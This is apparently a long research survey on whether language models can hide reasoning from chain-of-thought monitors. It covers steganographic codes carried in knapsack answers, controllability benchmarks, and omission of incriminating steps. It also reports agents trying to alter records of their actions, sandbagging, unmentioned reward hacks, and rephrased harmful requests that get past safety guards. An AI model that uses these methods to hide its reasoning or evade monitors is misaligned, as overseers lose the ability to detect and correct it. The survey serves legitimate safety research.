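The researchers tested whether the successful models relied on their hidden values by changing one value and letting the model continue from there.

Suppose the total wraps around at 3 and the inputs are 1, 2, 2 and 1. The correct running totals are 1, 0, 2 and 0. The experimenter changes the second total from 0 to 1. A model that uses the totals in its text will continue with 0 and 1, carrying the error forward, while one that recomputes them from the prompt will return to 2 and 0.

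Qwen seems to have redone the sum silently while it was short and relied on the hidden text after that. When the researchers changed the first, second, third or fourth value, Qwen carried the error into 2.5%, 8%, 19% and 45% of the later values, respectively. For errors further along, the share was between 80% and 95%. Schulz and colleagues put the limit of silent calculation at about three or four steps, which is also roughly where the unsuccessful models went wrong.

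The results were less clear for other models. On the running total, Inkling-Small followed the error in 53% of later values and returned to the correct ones in 24%. Nemotron-3-Super, after the same kind of training, followed it in 28% and returned in 43%. The remaining values matched neither. Even on the shell game, Nemotron was about evenly split. The test shows whether a model relies on the text or the silent calculation when the two disagree, but not necessarily how it works when they agree, because a planted error puts it in an unfamiliar situation. The researchers call the evidence good but not conclusive, which seems right for Qwen and Inkling-Small but slightly too strong for Nemotron.

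### A task full of arbitrary choices

Models learned hidden reasoning quickly in one kind of cover text, attempts at the knapsack problem. In this problem, the solver chooses items to maximize their total value without exceeding a weight limit. The prompt told the model to try a series of random packings and report the best. Nobody expects a particular choice in a random packing, so the model could use some of those choices to carry its hidden values.

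Given only a prompt and examples, GPT-5.5 tracked a two-state total over 24 steps and encoded every step correctly. Its final answer was right 92% of the time, compared with 46% without written reasoning and 50% expected from guessing. The other eight models all failed, including Claude Sonnet 5, which didn't refuse this version of the task. Most fell to chance within the first few steps.

Reinforcement learning also worked. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from chance to 100% on a nine-step problem in about 20 training steps. It had failed on a five-step problem when the cover was an ordinary maths answer. Under supervised training, a larger Qwen model took 50 training steps to reach 99%, though it had mastered passing messages by the first test at step 25.

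These runs rewarded or demonstrated each hidden value, which no real developer would do. The researchers therefore ran another in which the accuracy part of the reward depended only on the final answer. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed near chance for all 40 steps. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, more than ten times as large, reached 100% by step 30. Its hidden values also became correct during training, even though nothing rewarded them.

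This is the most worrying result in the study, because developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding only the outcome. However, the model did not have to invent a hidden code, because the prompt described the scheme and the hidden problem. It only had to discover that using the scheme was worthwhile. Its text also stayed too suspicious to count as covert, which the researchers define as a suspicion score of 3 or below. The score averaged 5.2 over the run and was still around 4 when training stopped, but it was falling, so a longer run might have reached 3.

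### Why doing both at once may be hard

Since models readily learn to hide values and to calculate in a code, the difficulty must come from doing both at once. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the model has too much to do in a single forward pass, where it must read the last hidden value, update it, encode the result and continue a sensible answer to the visible question. A model that only passes a message doesn't have to update the value, and one that calculates in an open code doesn't have to keep up a visible answer. In the knapsack task, the model can make the choices that carry the code without reasoning about them, so hidden reasoning becomes nearly as easy as reasoning in the open code.

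They present this as a hypothesis, since they didn't design the experiments to test it. One of their results doesn't fit it well. Some of the formatting schemes store one value per sentence instead of one per word, which gives the model many forward passes it could use to prepare the next value. Prompted models still failed to be accurate while appearing innocent.

Part of the problem may be that models lose their place in the text. The researchers sometimes saw a model skip one value and shift all the later ones, as if it had lost count. The knapsack answers come in numbered lines, which would make it easier both to find the last value and to hide the next. Testing a cover text with numbered lines but no arbitrary choices would help to separate the effect of the numbering from that of the choices.

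### Karpov's tests of prompted models

Karpov reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2026 with a different class of scheme that constrains the wording of the answer. In the messaging test, 34 models from six families each had to answer an everyday question while hiding a sequence of numbers that followed a simple pattern.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, encoding 92% of the numbers correctly when the message had four digits and getting the whole message right 54% of the time. Accuracy fell as messages grew, to 79% at eight digits, 29% at 16 and 12% at 50. Many of the errors came from numbers with more than one digit, as Opus 4.5 hid every message of eight single-digit numbers perfectly. The monitor caught only about 1% of its messages made of single-digit numbers. Average accuracy rose with newer Claude Opus models, from 43% for Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5.

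Karpov tested whether five models could hide their reasoning while solving arithmetic problems, equations and mazes. Karpov set the difficulty separately for each model, keeping only problems that the model could solve with a normal chain of thought but not by answering directly. A hidden solution counted as a success only if it was correct, the monitor did not detect it, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered directly and when it wrote 400 full stops first. No model succeeded on more than 11% of the problems in any category, and most scored zero.

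Both models solved more problems after writing full stops than when they hid their reasoning in the code, so any gain from writing more did not depend on the code. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with full stops but not with hidden reasoning, and none the other way round. For GPT-5.4, the counts were 18 and 9.

That comparison somewhat disadvantages the code, because a model writing full stops doesn't have to answer a second question or get past a monitor. Some models also failed because they refused, and others because they ignored the instruction and reasoned openly. The low success rate therefore shows that prompting rarely produces the behaviour, but it doesn't necessarily show that the models can't do it.

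The two studies disagree about which codes are easy. Two formatting schemes failed Karpov's screening for every model, while Schulz and colleagues found that models could use formatting well. Karpov's versions required the model to convert each digit to binary first, which may explain the difference. *StegoBench*, a 2026 benchmark of 18 schemes, found that supervised training works when hiding a message requires only local choices between words, but is much less reliable when the scheme depends on the structure or overall statistics of the text. Bigger models weren't consistently better. Negative results on a few schemes are therefore weak evidence about untested ones.

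Reasoning in an open code also gets harder as the code gets more complex. The code in the learnability study had only five words. Karpov cites *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025), which tested ten models on 28 ciphers and found that the models lost accuracy when they reasoned in the harder ones.

### A small gain from 2025

Before these studies, the best evidence for steganographic reasoning came from *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4.5 had to track which way something was facing while answering another question. According to Schulz and colleagues, it was right 72.1% of the time with no encoding, and 75.6% and 75.5% of the time with two subtle encoding schemes. Zolkowski and colleagues took this gain, which was largest on short sequences, as an early sign of encoded reasoning.

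OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven models of about the same ability. They noticed that the instructions for using the codes also explained the hidden task more fully than the baseline prompt did. When they added the same explanation to the baseline, without asking the models to encode anything, six of the seven models improved by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points. One coding scheme then no longer had an advantage over the baseline in any model.

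In a larger follow-up with about 1,000 samples per condition, the other scheme still helped two models, GPT-5-nano by 3.7 points and Qwen3-235B by 5.3. Qwen3-235B gained most on the longest sequences, which would fit with keeping a hidden record, but the text contained no such record. Decoding it recovered the hidden states at or below chance, and answers with better-encoded text were no more likely to be correct.

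The models didn't simply benefit from writing more before they answered, either. On the longest sequences, Qwen3-235B scored 58.3% when told to encode, compared with 49.9% with the improved baseline and 48.6% when it wrote a full ordinary answer first. The researchers' best guess is that the instruction encouraged the model to go through the problem one move at a time, even though it never used the code, but they haven't tested this. They also couldn't test GPT-4.5 itself, so the original gain might have had another cause, though it is now weak evidence of hidden reasoning.

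### Which way the limits cut

Schulz and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what models can learn, and the study's design supports that. They told the models exactly what to do, and in most of the training they showed or rewarded each correct value. The hidden problems were also far simpler than planning an escape from a server. A model that learned by accident to reason covertly would have none of this help, and it would also have to control its own chain of thought.

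The bound could also be too low because the schemes may have been harder than necessary, and the knapsack task shows how much difference an easier scheme makes. Letting the models design their own schemes only partly addresses this, because the prompted models had one attempt and the model trained by reinforcement learning was fairly small. The researchers think an easy, inconspicuous scheme that works in any text is possible but unlikely.

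The more serious gap is that none of these studies applied the strongest training to the strongest models. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 only with prompts and examples, and used open models for reinforcement learning and supervised training. In the knapsack experiments with prompting and reinforcement learning, only the more capable models succeeded. Size helped less in supervised training, where Inkling, the largest model at 975 billion parameters, was still near chance after 2,000 steps. Schulz and colleagues couldn't afford to run the stronger tests on leading developers' models, so they ask the developers to do it.

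The knapsack result matters outside puzzles because software agents make many choices that nobody checks closely, such as what to name a variable. Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay particular attention to these choices. An agent's transcript may offer more opportunities to use a code than the maths answers on which most of the training failed, but how many more is unknown because none of these experiments used realistic agent transcripts.

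Better silent reasoning could also reduce how much a model needs to write in code. A model that can manage only three or four steps without writing anything down must write and reread a hidden value every few steps. One that can manage 20 would need far fewer hidden values for the same calculation, and one that could do the whole calculation silently would need the code only to pass on the result.

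## How far models can choose the wording of their reasoning

Schulz and colleagues had their models hide values in the reply, where models follow instructions about wording fairly well. A code would have to work in the chain of thought to get past a monitor that reads it, and models have much less control over their wording there. A model that can use an odd vocabulary consistently in its answers may never start using it in its reasoning.

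Researchers use "controllability" to mean how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its own chain of thought. Leading models had very little of it in early 2026, which OpenAI considered good news for safety. Newer models have more, and they can also solve harder problems without writing out any reasoning.

### One instruction in two places

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models follow instructions in their reasoning and in their answers. It paired 300 questions in maths, science and common sense with six kinds of instruction: use a particular language, stay under a word limit, finish with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), write only in capitals, or leave out commas. The instruction applied to the reasoning in one run and to the answer in another, and an automatic check tested whether the model complied.

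Six open models complied with instructions 57.3% of the time in their answers but only 15.6% of the time in their reasoning. Even 15.6% overstates their control, because models could meet some instructions by chance. The researchers set each word limit so that the model would meet it a fifth of the time without being instructed, and English was one of the seven languages a model could be told to use. A model that always reasoned in English and ignored every instruction would still score about (1/5 + 1/7) ÷ 6, or 6%.

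Compliance also varied widely between instructions. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in the requested language every time, but no model ever reasoned in JSON or in capitals. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B managed to write JSON in 75% of its answers, so the failure to reason in JSON wasn't due to an inability to write it.

### OpenAI's tests of 13 models

In March 2026, OpenAI published a larger set of tests called CoT-Control, described in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. CoT-Control has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid keywords that matter to the problem, write only in lower case, or add a given word to every sentence.

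The 13 models followed the instructions in their reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, although *The First Few Tokens Matter* notes that they readily followed such instructions in their final answers. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding can't be the main reason for the low compliance.

Kwon and colleagues see low scores as a problem because people may want to read reasoning in their own language or in a format that a program can check. OpenAI calls the same weakness "a feature, not a bug". If a model can't avoid a word when a user asks, it probably can't avoid it to mislead a monitor either. The two positions are compatible because control over reasoning could help a developer get a clear record but could also help a misaligned model spoil that record.

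OpenAI also found that larger open models scored somewhat higher, though the gains levelled off, and that models scored lower when they reasoned for longer. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, the score of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell more than tenfold. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new ones.

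Part of the effect of length may come from the scoring, because a single stray capital letter can make a whole chain of thought count as a failure. If a model slips in any given sentence with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of getting through n sentences without a slip is

(1 − q)ⁿ

A model that slips once per 1,000 sentences on average would get through 100 sentences without a slip 90% of the time, but through 2,000 only 14% of the time. These slips give a monitor some protection, because one plain word in a long coded passage can reveal what the rest is about.

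### Avoiding a word or replacing it

The instruction most relevant to coded vocabulary is to avoid a given word. In the original CoT-Control tests, a model also failed this instruction if it used a synonym. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), working with METR, dropped that rule. A model that writes "chance" for "probability" therefore fails the original version but passes the newer one, as the multiplication model would have done when it replaced the asterisk with "times". The original version comes closer to testing whether a model can keep a subject out of its reasoning, while the newer one tests whether it can keep out a particular string of letters. Neither requires the model to pick an unrelated word and keep calculating with it, as a codebook would.

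In one transcript, GPT-OSS-20B had to solve a problem about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle without writing "uncertainty", and it avoided the word by never naming the principle. On another problem, it avoided "overlap" until almost the end. In an example with several forbidden words, it failed completely.

Nishimura-Gasparian mainly wanted to know how easily training could raise these low scores. Training four open models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions raised their average score on CoT-Control from 2.9% to 8.8%. The training instructions came from ReasonIF, so most differed from those in the test. Avoiding words was among the skills that improved most. So little training probably taught the models nothing new, which suggests they already had the ability but rarely used it.

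Developers are unlikely to train models on purpose to control the wording of their reasoning, but ordinary training might have the same effect. CoT-Control scores rose from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and Nishimura-Gasparian thought OpenAI seemed unsure why.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* traces many of the failures to how models habitually begin their reasoning. Two of the models it examined began nearly every chain of thought with the same word, so instructions to write in capitals or number the sentences failed at the first word. When the researchers disrupted this habit and showed the models examples of compliance, average compliance rose by 34 to 41 percentage points. Most of the gain came on instructions to add text or change its style. Compliance with instructions to avoid words improved less consistently.

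Scores across 12 models also suggest that avoiding words is a separate ability from adding text or changing its style. Models that were good at adding text tended to be good at changing its style but were, if anything, slightly worse at omitting words. Models that could omit a given word tended to be able to avoid the first person. An overall controllability score averages these abilities, so a model might score badly because it can't start a sentence in capitals, yet still be able to leave out an incriminating word, which doesn't require an unusual opening.

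### What restricted wording costs

A model that follows an instruction about its wording may reason worse as a result. One of Nishimura-Gasparian's trained models wrote "meow" between its words as instructed, but the text contained no coherent reasoning. Overall, the training had mixed effects on accuracy.

A small, week-long experiment measured more directly how much accuracy models lose when the wording of their reasoning is restricted. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had to reason in rhyme, in short words, with a small vocabulary or in numbers alone. The researchers deleted any text that broke the rule and scored the answers on a scale from 0, the model's accuracy with no reasoning, to 100, its accuracy with free reasoning. Restricted reasoning was better than none except when the models reasoned in numbers alone about non-mathematical questions. The restrictions affected the two models' accuracy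 very differently, for no obvious reason.

The researchers' best guess is that following a rule competes with solving the problem, and that stranger rules reduce performance more. They doubt that the models were translating their thoughts into the permitted words. A small Qwen model did better on school arithmetic when it reasoned only in emojis than when it answered immediately, but few of its emoji strings had any visible connection to the problem. The extra forward passes alone may have helped, in which case a model can benefit from reasoning in a strange vocabulary even if the words mean nothing. The measured drops in performance are rough, because deleting text partway through the reasoning can itself confuse a model.

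The same researchers penalised the Qwen model for reasoning at length. It started shortening people's names to single letters, and used a different letter or symbol when two names clashed. It did the same on another set of questions. This wasn't much of a code, since a reader could easily work out who was who. But nobody had asked the model to replace the names or penalised it for using them. Developers also have an ordinary reason to shorten reasoning, because longer reasoning costs more money.

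### What changed later in 2026

Controllability and unwritten reasoning seem to depend on different parts of development. In November, Pachocki and colleagues linked controllability to reinforcement learning and model-generated data, and unwritten reasoning to better pretraining and some changes to the architecture.

They judge pretraining by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

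perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from eight equally likely ones. Pretraining works by lowering this number. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without written reasoning, even after later training. If so, the trend will be hard to avoid, because developers would have to give up one of their main ways of improving models.

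Architecture may add to the effect. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers more than once before writing a token. Such a model can perform more consecutive steps of computation between tokens.

The finding about reinforcement learning appears to conflict with the OLMo run, in which the same kind of training sharply reduced control. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that OLMo trained only on mathematics, where following instructions about wording earns no reward. Commercial models also train on tasks that reward following the user's instructions, and this might make them somewhat more likely to follow instructions about their reasoning too.

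*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports the UK institute's December findings from tests of models before their release. The findings support a warning that the institute gave in May. The clearest measured change was GPT-6 Astra's jump from 6-minute to 40-minute problems in mathematics done without written reasoning.

The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The institute gave explicit instructions in these tests and has no figure for how often models do the same in ordinary use. In a separate simulation, where the monitor had access only to the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones did.

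Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported a marked drop in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. But METR found no evidence that OpenAI's agents had successfully tampered with their own reasoning, even though some had tried to alter records of what they did.

### Coded words or missing ones

Models should find coded vocabulary easier to keep up as they gain control over their wording, but they should also need it less as they get better at reasoning without writing. A code is useful only on tasks that need written steps, and only for as long as the model can stick to it. If a model could do 20 steps silently and keep to a code for 200, the code would help with tasks of 21 to 200 steps. Raising the silent limit to 100 would shrink that range by nearly half. If the model could also keep to the code for 1,000 steps,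 the range would be much larger than it was originally. The UK institute's results suggest that both limits are rising, but they can't show which is rising faster because one is measured in minutes of a student's time and the other in words.

A model would rarely need to disguise every step. An agent that planned to delete a company's records might take hundreds of ordinary steps, such as listing files and checking permissions, and only one or two that a monitor would flag. If it could work out those few steps silently, it could leave them out of its written reasoning. This is simpler than using a code, since the model wouldn't have to choose a substitute, use it consistently and interpret it correctly later.

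Most of the known cases look more like omission than renaming. The penalised models in OpenAI's coding experiment and Google's accidental run stopped mentioning many of their hacks, and there is no sign that they renamed them. 凤凰网科技 also reports an OpenAI finding that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn they are being monitored.

A model is more likely to use a code when it needs the sensitive words to keep track of its intermediate steps, as in the coin task. Better control over wording would help it keep using its substitute words, but wouldn't necessarily help it hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text, which has been much harder for models to learn.

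For now, unwritten reasoning looks like the greater problem for monitors, partly because a codebook would not help them with a step that the model never wrote. Models have also become better at controlling their wording, but that control still breaks down over very long texts, whereas a single model brought a jump in the ability to do mathematics without writing out the steps.

### How well controllability predicts monitorability

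Controllability is a proxy for whether a model could hide misaligned goals from a monitor. A better test would use models that really had such goals and see whether they could hide them, but that test is hard to build. OpenAI treats controllability scores as an early warning, and in March it began reporting them alongside new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* checked whether more controllable models are harder to monitor. In one test, a monitor read a model's reasoning about a physics question and had to identify the theorems it used. In another, the monitor had to tell whether a hint in the prompt had influenced the answer. The table gives rank correlations across 12 models. A negative number means that models with more of that kind of control tended to be harder to monitor.

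| Kind of control | Identifying theorems | Noticing the influence of hints |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text or changing its style (six instructions) | 0.29 to 0.74 | 0.01 to 0.43 |
| Omitting a given word | −0.55 | −0.35 |
| Avoiding the first person | −0.37 | −0.13 |

Omission is the kind of control that most threatens monitoring, and in these two tests it correlated with worse monitoring. But the evidence is weak, because with 12 models even a correlation of −0.55 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. On a test involving moral judgements, every kind of control correlated with better monitoring, but most models scored near the bottom of that test, so their ranking may be mostly noise.

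The paper also cites an experiment by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026), who trained models on documents about monitoring. Controllability predicted whether the models then obscured their reasoning, but this again depended on the kind of control. A model's ability to switch between capital and small letters did not predict whether it would obscure its reasoning.

A low score doesn't rule out coded reasoning. As Nishimura-Gasparian points out, a model might be able to control its reasoning but not do so when prompted, and might use that ability if it had a motive of its own. Training can also produce a code without any instruction to use one, as it did in the coin experiment. A low score is therefore some reassurance that a model can't disguise its reasoning on demand, but it doesn't rule out habits the model has already learned in training.

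A high controllability score can also mislead. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* measures more directly what a monitor can learn from the reasoning. Longer reasoning raises that measure and lowers controllability, so both results suggest that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. But a model that does most of its reasoning without writing it down may write only a few sentences, and avoiding a word is much easier in three sentences than in three hundred. Its controllability score could rise without any improvement in its control over wording. To compare an older model with a newer one fairly, a tester would have to use reasoning of similar length from both.

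## What monitors catch when the wording changes

Controllability indicates what a model might be able to hide. A more direct test is to give a monitor the model's reasoning and count how much misbehaviour it finds. Most such tests change the tone of a text or look at what it leaves out, and hardly any change what its words mean. Monitors still fail many of them, though how badly depends partly on how the tests are scored.

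### Keeping score

A monitor usually gives each transcript a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Its true positive rate, or catch rate, is the share of transcripts with misbehaviour that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and a monitor can catch everything by flagging everything. To compare monitors fairly, testers often set each monitor's threshold to give the same low false positive rate, such as 1%, and then compare catch rates.

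Even a 1% false positive rate can be high when misbehaviour is rare. If 100 of 100,000 agent runs involve misbehaviour and the monitor catches 90 of them, it also wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900 runs, so only about one alarm in 12 is real.

Some studies instead report a single figure, such as AUROC or g-mean². AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC covers every threshold, it can be high for a monitor that catches little at the strict threshold a developer would use. OpenAI uses g-mean², the true positive rate multiplied by the share of harmless transcripts the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags 90% of bad transcripts and 1% of harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89, and one that flags everything scores 0.

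Results also depend on what the monitor reads. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI compared monitors that saw the reasoning, the actions and outputs, or both. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, all three also saw the inputs, so each would have had access to a definition in the prompt.

An average catch rate can hide a monitor's failure on cases that only the reasoning reveals. Suppose a tester has 200 transcripts with misbehaviour. In 180 of them, the agent's actions give it away, such as deleting a file that its instructions protect. In the other 20, the agent deliberately does poor work, which looks like an honest failure to anyone who hasn't read the reasoning. If the agent starts describing its intentions in unfamiliar words, the monitor could miss all 20 of those cases and still catch 90% of the misbehaviour.

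| | Visible in the actions (180) | Visible only in the reasoning (20) | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor reads both, ordinary wording | 171 (95%) | 16 (80%) | 187 (93.5%) |
| Monitor reads both, changed wording | 171 (95%) | 2 (10%) | 173 (86.5%) |
| Monitor reads actions only | 171 (95%) | 0 (0%) | 171 (85.5%) |

The overall catch rate falls by only 7 points, but the monitor has lost nearly all the benefit of reading the reasoning. Reporting the two groups separately would show this. The tester would also need more cases of the second kind, because a result of 2 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%.

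### Reasoning disguised as another subject

Emmons and colleagues provided the main baseline for 2025. They gave two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graduate-level science questions and told them to make their reasoning appear to be about a different science. A model solving a physics problem might have to write as if it were doing chemistry. The monitor then had to judge whether the text contained reasoning about the real subject.

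The researchers kept only questions where written reasoning clearly helped, which left 59 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even with coaching, neither model could evade the monitor without losing a lot of accuracy. This result supported the idea that a model can't easily disguise reasoning it needs.

Another team repeated the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the result held for all three. The team used 152 questions on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better with written reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, though weaker than the models it monitored, reached an average AUROC of 0.82 against the most effective coaching, and the stronger o3 reached 0.94.

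In one transcript, Claude 4 Sonnet disguised a question about magnetism as a chemistry lab procedure. The monitor, GPT-4o, still recognised the physics because the text kept referring to electric and magnetic quantities. A thorough codebook would replace those terms too.

The monitors also raised many false alarms on undisguised reasoning, so the team chose thresholds that brought the false-alarm rate close to 5%. Some false alarms came from overlap between the sciences. One monitor reported 75% confidence that an ordinary biology answer contained chemistry. The answer mentioned the chemicals used to preserve cell samples.

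In these tests, the "chain of thought" was a step-by-step reply written with the models' separate reasoning mode switched off. When the team switched it on, monitors caught the models nearly every time, because the models began their reasoning by stating the plan to disguise the subject. That plan came from the prompt, so the result may not hold for a model that learned the habit in training and has no instruction to repeat.

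OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a newer test on a much stronger model, which had a similar result. OpenAI gave Astra mathematical side tasks to complete without alerting a monitor. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning that it needs to write down. However, the monitor was told to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier than looking for misbehaviour in general.

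### Monitor strength and the length of the reasoning

Tests of disguise cover only models that are trying to hide something. OpenAI built a broader set in December 2025, with 13 evaluations across 24 environments. They fall into three groups:

- **Intervention.** The tester changes something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer.
- **Process.** The problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
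- **Outcome.** The tester can check independently whether the model did something, such as cheating on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that read only actions, as in OpenAI's earlier coding experiment. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and reasoning monitors improved when they had more time to think. They improved faster with that time when they could read the chain of thought, at least in tests on OpenAI's o4-mini, possibly because actions contain less for a monitor to work out.

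Longer reasoning from the monitored model also helped. OpenAI found that a developer could often replace a large model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned for longer. The smaller model was easier to monitor and only slightly less capable, but it required more computing power. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

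A developer can also get more text to monitor by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint. In preliminary results, this improved monitoring more when the monitor could read the reasoning the model wrote before replying than when it saw only the reply. OpenAI infers that models are less forthcoming in their answers than in their reasoning.

The average also hid the very low monitorability that OpenAI found on one test of sycophancy, where models shift their judgement to please the user.

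A low score doesn't show whether a monitor failed because a word was redefined or because information was left out. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, draw a distinction much like the earlier one between coverage and legibility, but they count information as legible only if the monitor understands it. By that standard, a redefined word can be a failure of legibility. They also note that some omissions do no harm. For example, a monitor can still follow a model's long multiplication that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 if it knows that fact.

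A monitor's score can also fall by chance. To measure the effect of a hint, OpenAI samples each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. Only about two thirds of the hinted answers, (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6, can be due to the hint, and the scoring adjusts for this. But on some questions, a hint with no real effect will seem to work because of random variation in the samples, and the monitor then loses marks for correctly finding no influence.

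In a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, Guan and colleagues found an apparent drop late in a reinforcement learning run. They traced it to noise, which made up most of the remaining cases because the model had largely stopped underperforming by then. Their solution is to use 60% of the samples to choose the questions and the rest to score the monitor. With this change, too few valid questions remained late in the run to report a score.

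### The same intent in softer words

A monitor can also misjudge text whose words all keep their meaning. The best-measured case concerns users' requests, not chains of thought. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared three versions of each. One implied the aim, another stated it directly and the third bluntly. Language models and human annotators checked that the versions asked for the same thing, although the annotators had some trouble telling the direct version from the blunt one.

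Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open Google model, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. It answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

Seven monitors then judged the same requests. Four were text guards, models trained to label requests as safe or unsafe. The other three read the activations of the model receiving the request. Karne set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts.

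| Monitor | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect, refused by the model: flagged | Indirect, answered by the model: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 94% | 43% | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 99% | 45% | 71% | 22% |
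| Latent Guard | 87% | 44% | 66% | 24% |

The last column matters most, because a flag adds little when the model would have refused anyway. As in the example of the 200 transcripts, an average over all requests overstates how well the monitors do on the requests the model answers. AUROC is misleading too, since the linear probe scored 0.91 on indirect requests but caught only 21% of those the model answered.

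Karne checked whether the softer requests were also milder, which would mean the model was right to answer them. The check covered the 344 requests that the model refused when they were blunt but answered in a softer version. Two automatic graders compared the answers with the original requests, and for 297 of the 344, both found at least one harmful answer. Milder requests may therefore explain some of the cases, but not most. The monitors missed between 153 and 321 of these 344 requests.

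Combining monitors didn't help much, because they tended to miss the same requests. Karne tested pairs that flagged a request whenever either monitor did. With the combined false positive rate held to 1%, no pair did better than the best single monitor.

The likely reason is that the monitors treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Karne calculated the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on blunt and indirect requests, then added it to the guard's activations while it read indirect requests that the model had answered. With the text unchanged, the guard flagged all of these requests, up from 26%. A difference calculated from harmless requests raised the rate to 96%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Karne treats this result, from one intervention on one guard, as consistent with the explanation but not proof of it.

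These guards received the whole request, so the failure resembles elicitation error, in which a monitor misclassifies behaviour despite having the information it needs. Training can reduce that kind of error. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the rest.

| Training examples | Indirect requests caught, of those the model answered | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
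|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

Any of the first, second and third versions that involved training also included ordinary harmless requests, but only the last version included harmless requests in all three wordings. Without these, the guard learned to treat indirect wording itself as suspicious. Including them lowered the catch rate slightly but removed most of the false alarms on indirect requests. The average catch rate on 24 other benchmarks rose from 44% to 55%.

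The repaired guard still flagged too many innocent questions, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Adding harmless examples with words like "kill", along with a penalty for changing the guard's scores on harmless text, halved these false alarms to 4.8%. But it also made the guard worse at catching harmful requests framed as persuasion. Training on ready-made safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, a more obvious remedy, wiped out the improvement on the other benchmarks.

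Chain-of-thought monitors may not share this weakness. They have much more text to read, and developers often use larger, general-purpose models as monitors. Of the seven monitors, gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 120 billion parameters and reasons from a written policy, was the least affected by wording. Karne's tests also covered only single requests in English. But *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on a study that found monitors much weaker when plain, innocent language replaced the original wording of the reasoning.

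### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

A model can also mislead a monitor without rewording anything. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, compared models told to hide an influence with models given no such instruction. In one task, the model chose between everyday options, such as two flights, and the prompt included an irrelevant detail, such as criticism of one airline's labour practices. In the implicit version, the user mentioned the detail in passing, while in the explicit version, the user told the model to act on it and conceal having done so.

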